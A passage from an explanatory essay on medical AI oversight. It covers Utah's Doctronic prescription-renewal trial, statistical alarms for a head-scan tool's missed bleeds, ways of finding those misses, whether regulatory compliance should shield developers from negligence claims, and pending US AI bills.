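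About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. In May, the Office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the trial should require access to patients' existing health records. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that praised the guardrails but called for independent evaluation and public reporting. The Office has since begun an independent review.

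The Office can end any trial agreement at any time and for any reason. The diagnose-and-treat trials also have a more definite trigger for intervention, a severe adverse event. The company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the insurance is meant to hold the AI to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient who wins a lawsuit will be paid, but the court still sets the standard of care. Utah now requires companies to carry such insurance or prove that they can pay claims themselves, and forbids them to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use.

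Patients can still sue, but under the Doctronic agreement the state's licensing division will not enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal. This seems inconsistent with the Office's published answers, which say of physicians that "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched".

### An alarm for missed bleeds

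A system that passes its first test may get worse after an update or a change of scanner. The simplest way to notice this is to count errors each month and investigate when there are too many.

The head-scan tool misses 25 bleeds a year, or 2.1 a month on average. If misses occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each monthly count. With an average of *m*, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

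*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

The chance of six or more misses is 1 minus the total of the chances for zero to five. For *m* = 2.1 it is about 2%, so a threshold of six misses would give a false alarm about once in four years. If the miss rate doubles, *m* is 4.2 and the chance rises to 24%. The table compares three settings.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarm about once in | Chance of sounding each month if the miss rate doubles |
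|---|---|---|
| 5 misses | 17 months | 40% |
| 6 misses | 4 years | 24% |
| 7 misses | 15 years | 13% |

At the middle setting, the alarm sounds an average of about four months after the miss rate doubles. By then the tool has missed about 17 bleeds, nearly nine more than usual. Five looks like the better setting, since a false alarm takes a few days of an engineer's time, while each missed bleed does $50,000 of harm on the earlier assumption.

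Pooling data across hospitals improves monitoring more than any change to the alarm setting. Ten hospitals of the same size would normally have a combined total of about 21 misses a month. An alarm set at 32 would sound falsely about once in six years, but would have a 95% chance of sounding in the first month if a bad update doubled the miss rate everywhere. The alarm would be nearly useless for detecting a fault at one hospital, which would add only two misses to the total. The developer should therefore monitor the total while each hospital monitors its own count.

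### Finding the misses

All these calculations assume that somebody discovers every missed bleed. A radiologist can spot a false alarm by looking at the flagged scan, but a miss looks the same as a healthy result until the patient gets worse. Some patients go to another hospital, and some recover without anyone knowing they had a bleed.

Suppose the hospital discovers only 40% of the misses, which normally comes to ten a year. If the miss rate doubles, it discovers 20 a year, or about 1.7 a month, and an alarm set at six a month would take about 11 years on average to sound. If the alarm did not sound, that would be very weak evidence of care unless the hospital could say how it looked for misses.

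One way to find missed bleeds is to have radiologists fully read a random sample of cleared scans. But as with referrals, 600 random scans would yield only about one missed bleed, far fewer than would turn up in the 600 scans the tool was least certain about. Reading only the uncertain scans would miss errors the tool makes confidently, such as the two-sided bleeds. A hospital could put most of its effort into the uncertain scans and also read a small random sample of the rest.

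Utah's third phase relies on random sampling, which can easily miss rare but dangerous errors. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were dangerous, a 5% sample would have a 77% chance of containing none of them. With a 10% sample, the chance would still be 59%. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected to the trial, arguing that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale.

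Following up cleared patients is usually cheaper. The hospital's software can list those who have another head scan, are admitted to hospital or die within 30 days, much as Singh and colleagues used unexpected return visits to find diagnostic errors. Radiologists then reread only those patients' first scans. Links to other hospitals' records and to death certificates would find more of these patients. Since some misses take weeks to appear, the hospital should count each miss in the month of the original scan and update that month's count as reports arrive.

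### Should compliance protect a defendant?

Suppose the tool stays within the regulator's 5% limit and a patient with a missed bleed sues. Under the usual American rule, in section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm, complying with a statute is evidence of reasonable care but does not prevent a finding of negligence. But in many states, an unexcused breach of a safety statute is negligence in itself.

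Federal law gives the makers of some medical devices much stronger protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during an operation. The FDA had granted the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that a federal statute barred his negligence and product liability claims because they would have imposed safety requirements beyond the FDA's. A patient can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's requirements if state law provides a matching claim.

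*Riegel* will seldom help an AI developer. Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market by an easier route, 510(k), in which the developer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court had let claims over such a device proceed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). According to the two opinions, review takes about 1,200 hours for a premarket approval and 20 for a 510(k) application. The developer of a general chatbot that has had no FDA review has no basis for the defence.

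Legislators could extend this protection by creating a safe harbour, a rule that a developer who meets a set standard is not liable. The majority in *Riegel* gave one of the better arguments for doing so. A jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, who are not in court. A regulator can consider both groups before hindsight affects the decision. A safe harbour could also reward developers for investigating their tools if they had to test for weaknesses and disclose the results to qualify. That would counter the fear that a company's own tests will be used against it.

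The developer meets the 5% limit at the higher threshold, although the lower one would prevent 15 of the 25 misses at little cost. If meeting the limit were a full defence, those 15 patients would have no claim against the developer, and the developer would lose its financial reason to lower the threshold until the regulator revised the rule. The regulator chose 5% because every vendor could meet it, so a full defence would in effect bring back the customary-practice standard.

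A vague standard is worse still. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots gives companies an affirmative defence if they adopt certain safety protocols, including a description of how licensed professionals took part in development. *Governing AI for Mental Health* objects that the law does not define meaningful involvement, so a company can qualify with very little input from professionals. Utah's trials of AI in medicine are more cautious, with safe harbours that protect companies from state enforcement but leave patients' claims intact.

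Any defence should cover only the choice that the regulator examined. A jury would have good reason to respect the regulator's decision if the developer had submitted figures for both thresholds and the regulator had chosen the higher one to reduce false alarms. It would have less reason to do so if the developer had submitted only the higher threshold. The defence should also end once a cheap improvement is discovered.

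### Proposals in Congress

Several bills would change the legal position of American developers, though none had become law by early December 2026. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the lawyer Kaitlyn Stone. June's draft Great American AI Act focuses on evaluation, according to a summary published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis within the Commerce Department, provide it with $100 million a year for 2027–2029, and have it license independent organisations to verify AI systems.

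*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, compares three later proposals for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). Each would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

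A small company's head-scan tool would probably fall outside all three. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could matter for chatbots, depending largely on who counts as a third party. A patient whose doctor relied on a chatbot might qualify, while Scott Winters, who asked ChatGPT for advice himself, might not.

Evaluation before release may also be weaker in practice than on paper. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which the federal evaluator could not block a model, and developers could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the evaluator has the staff and tools to keep up. It treated liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop.
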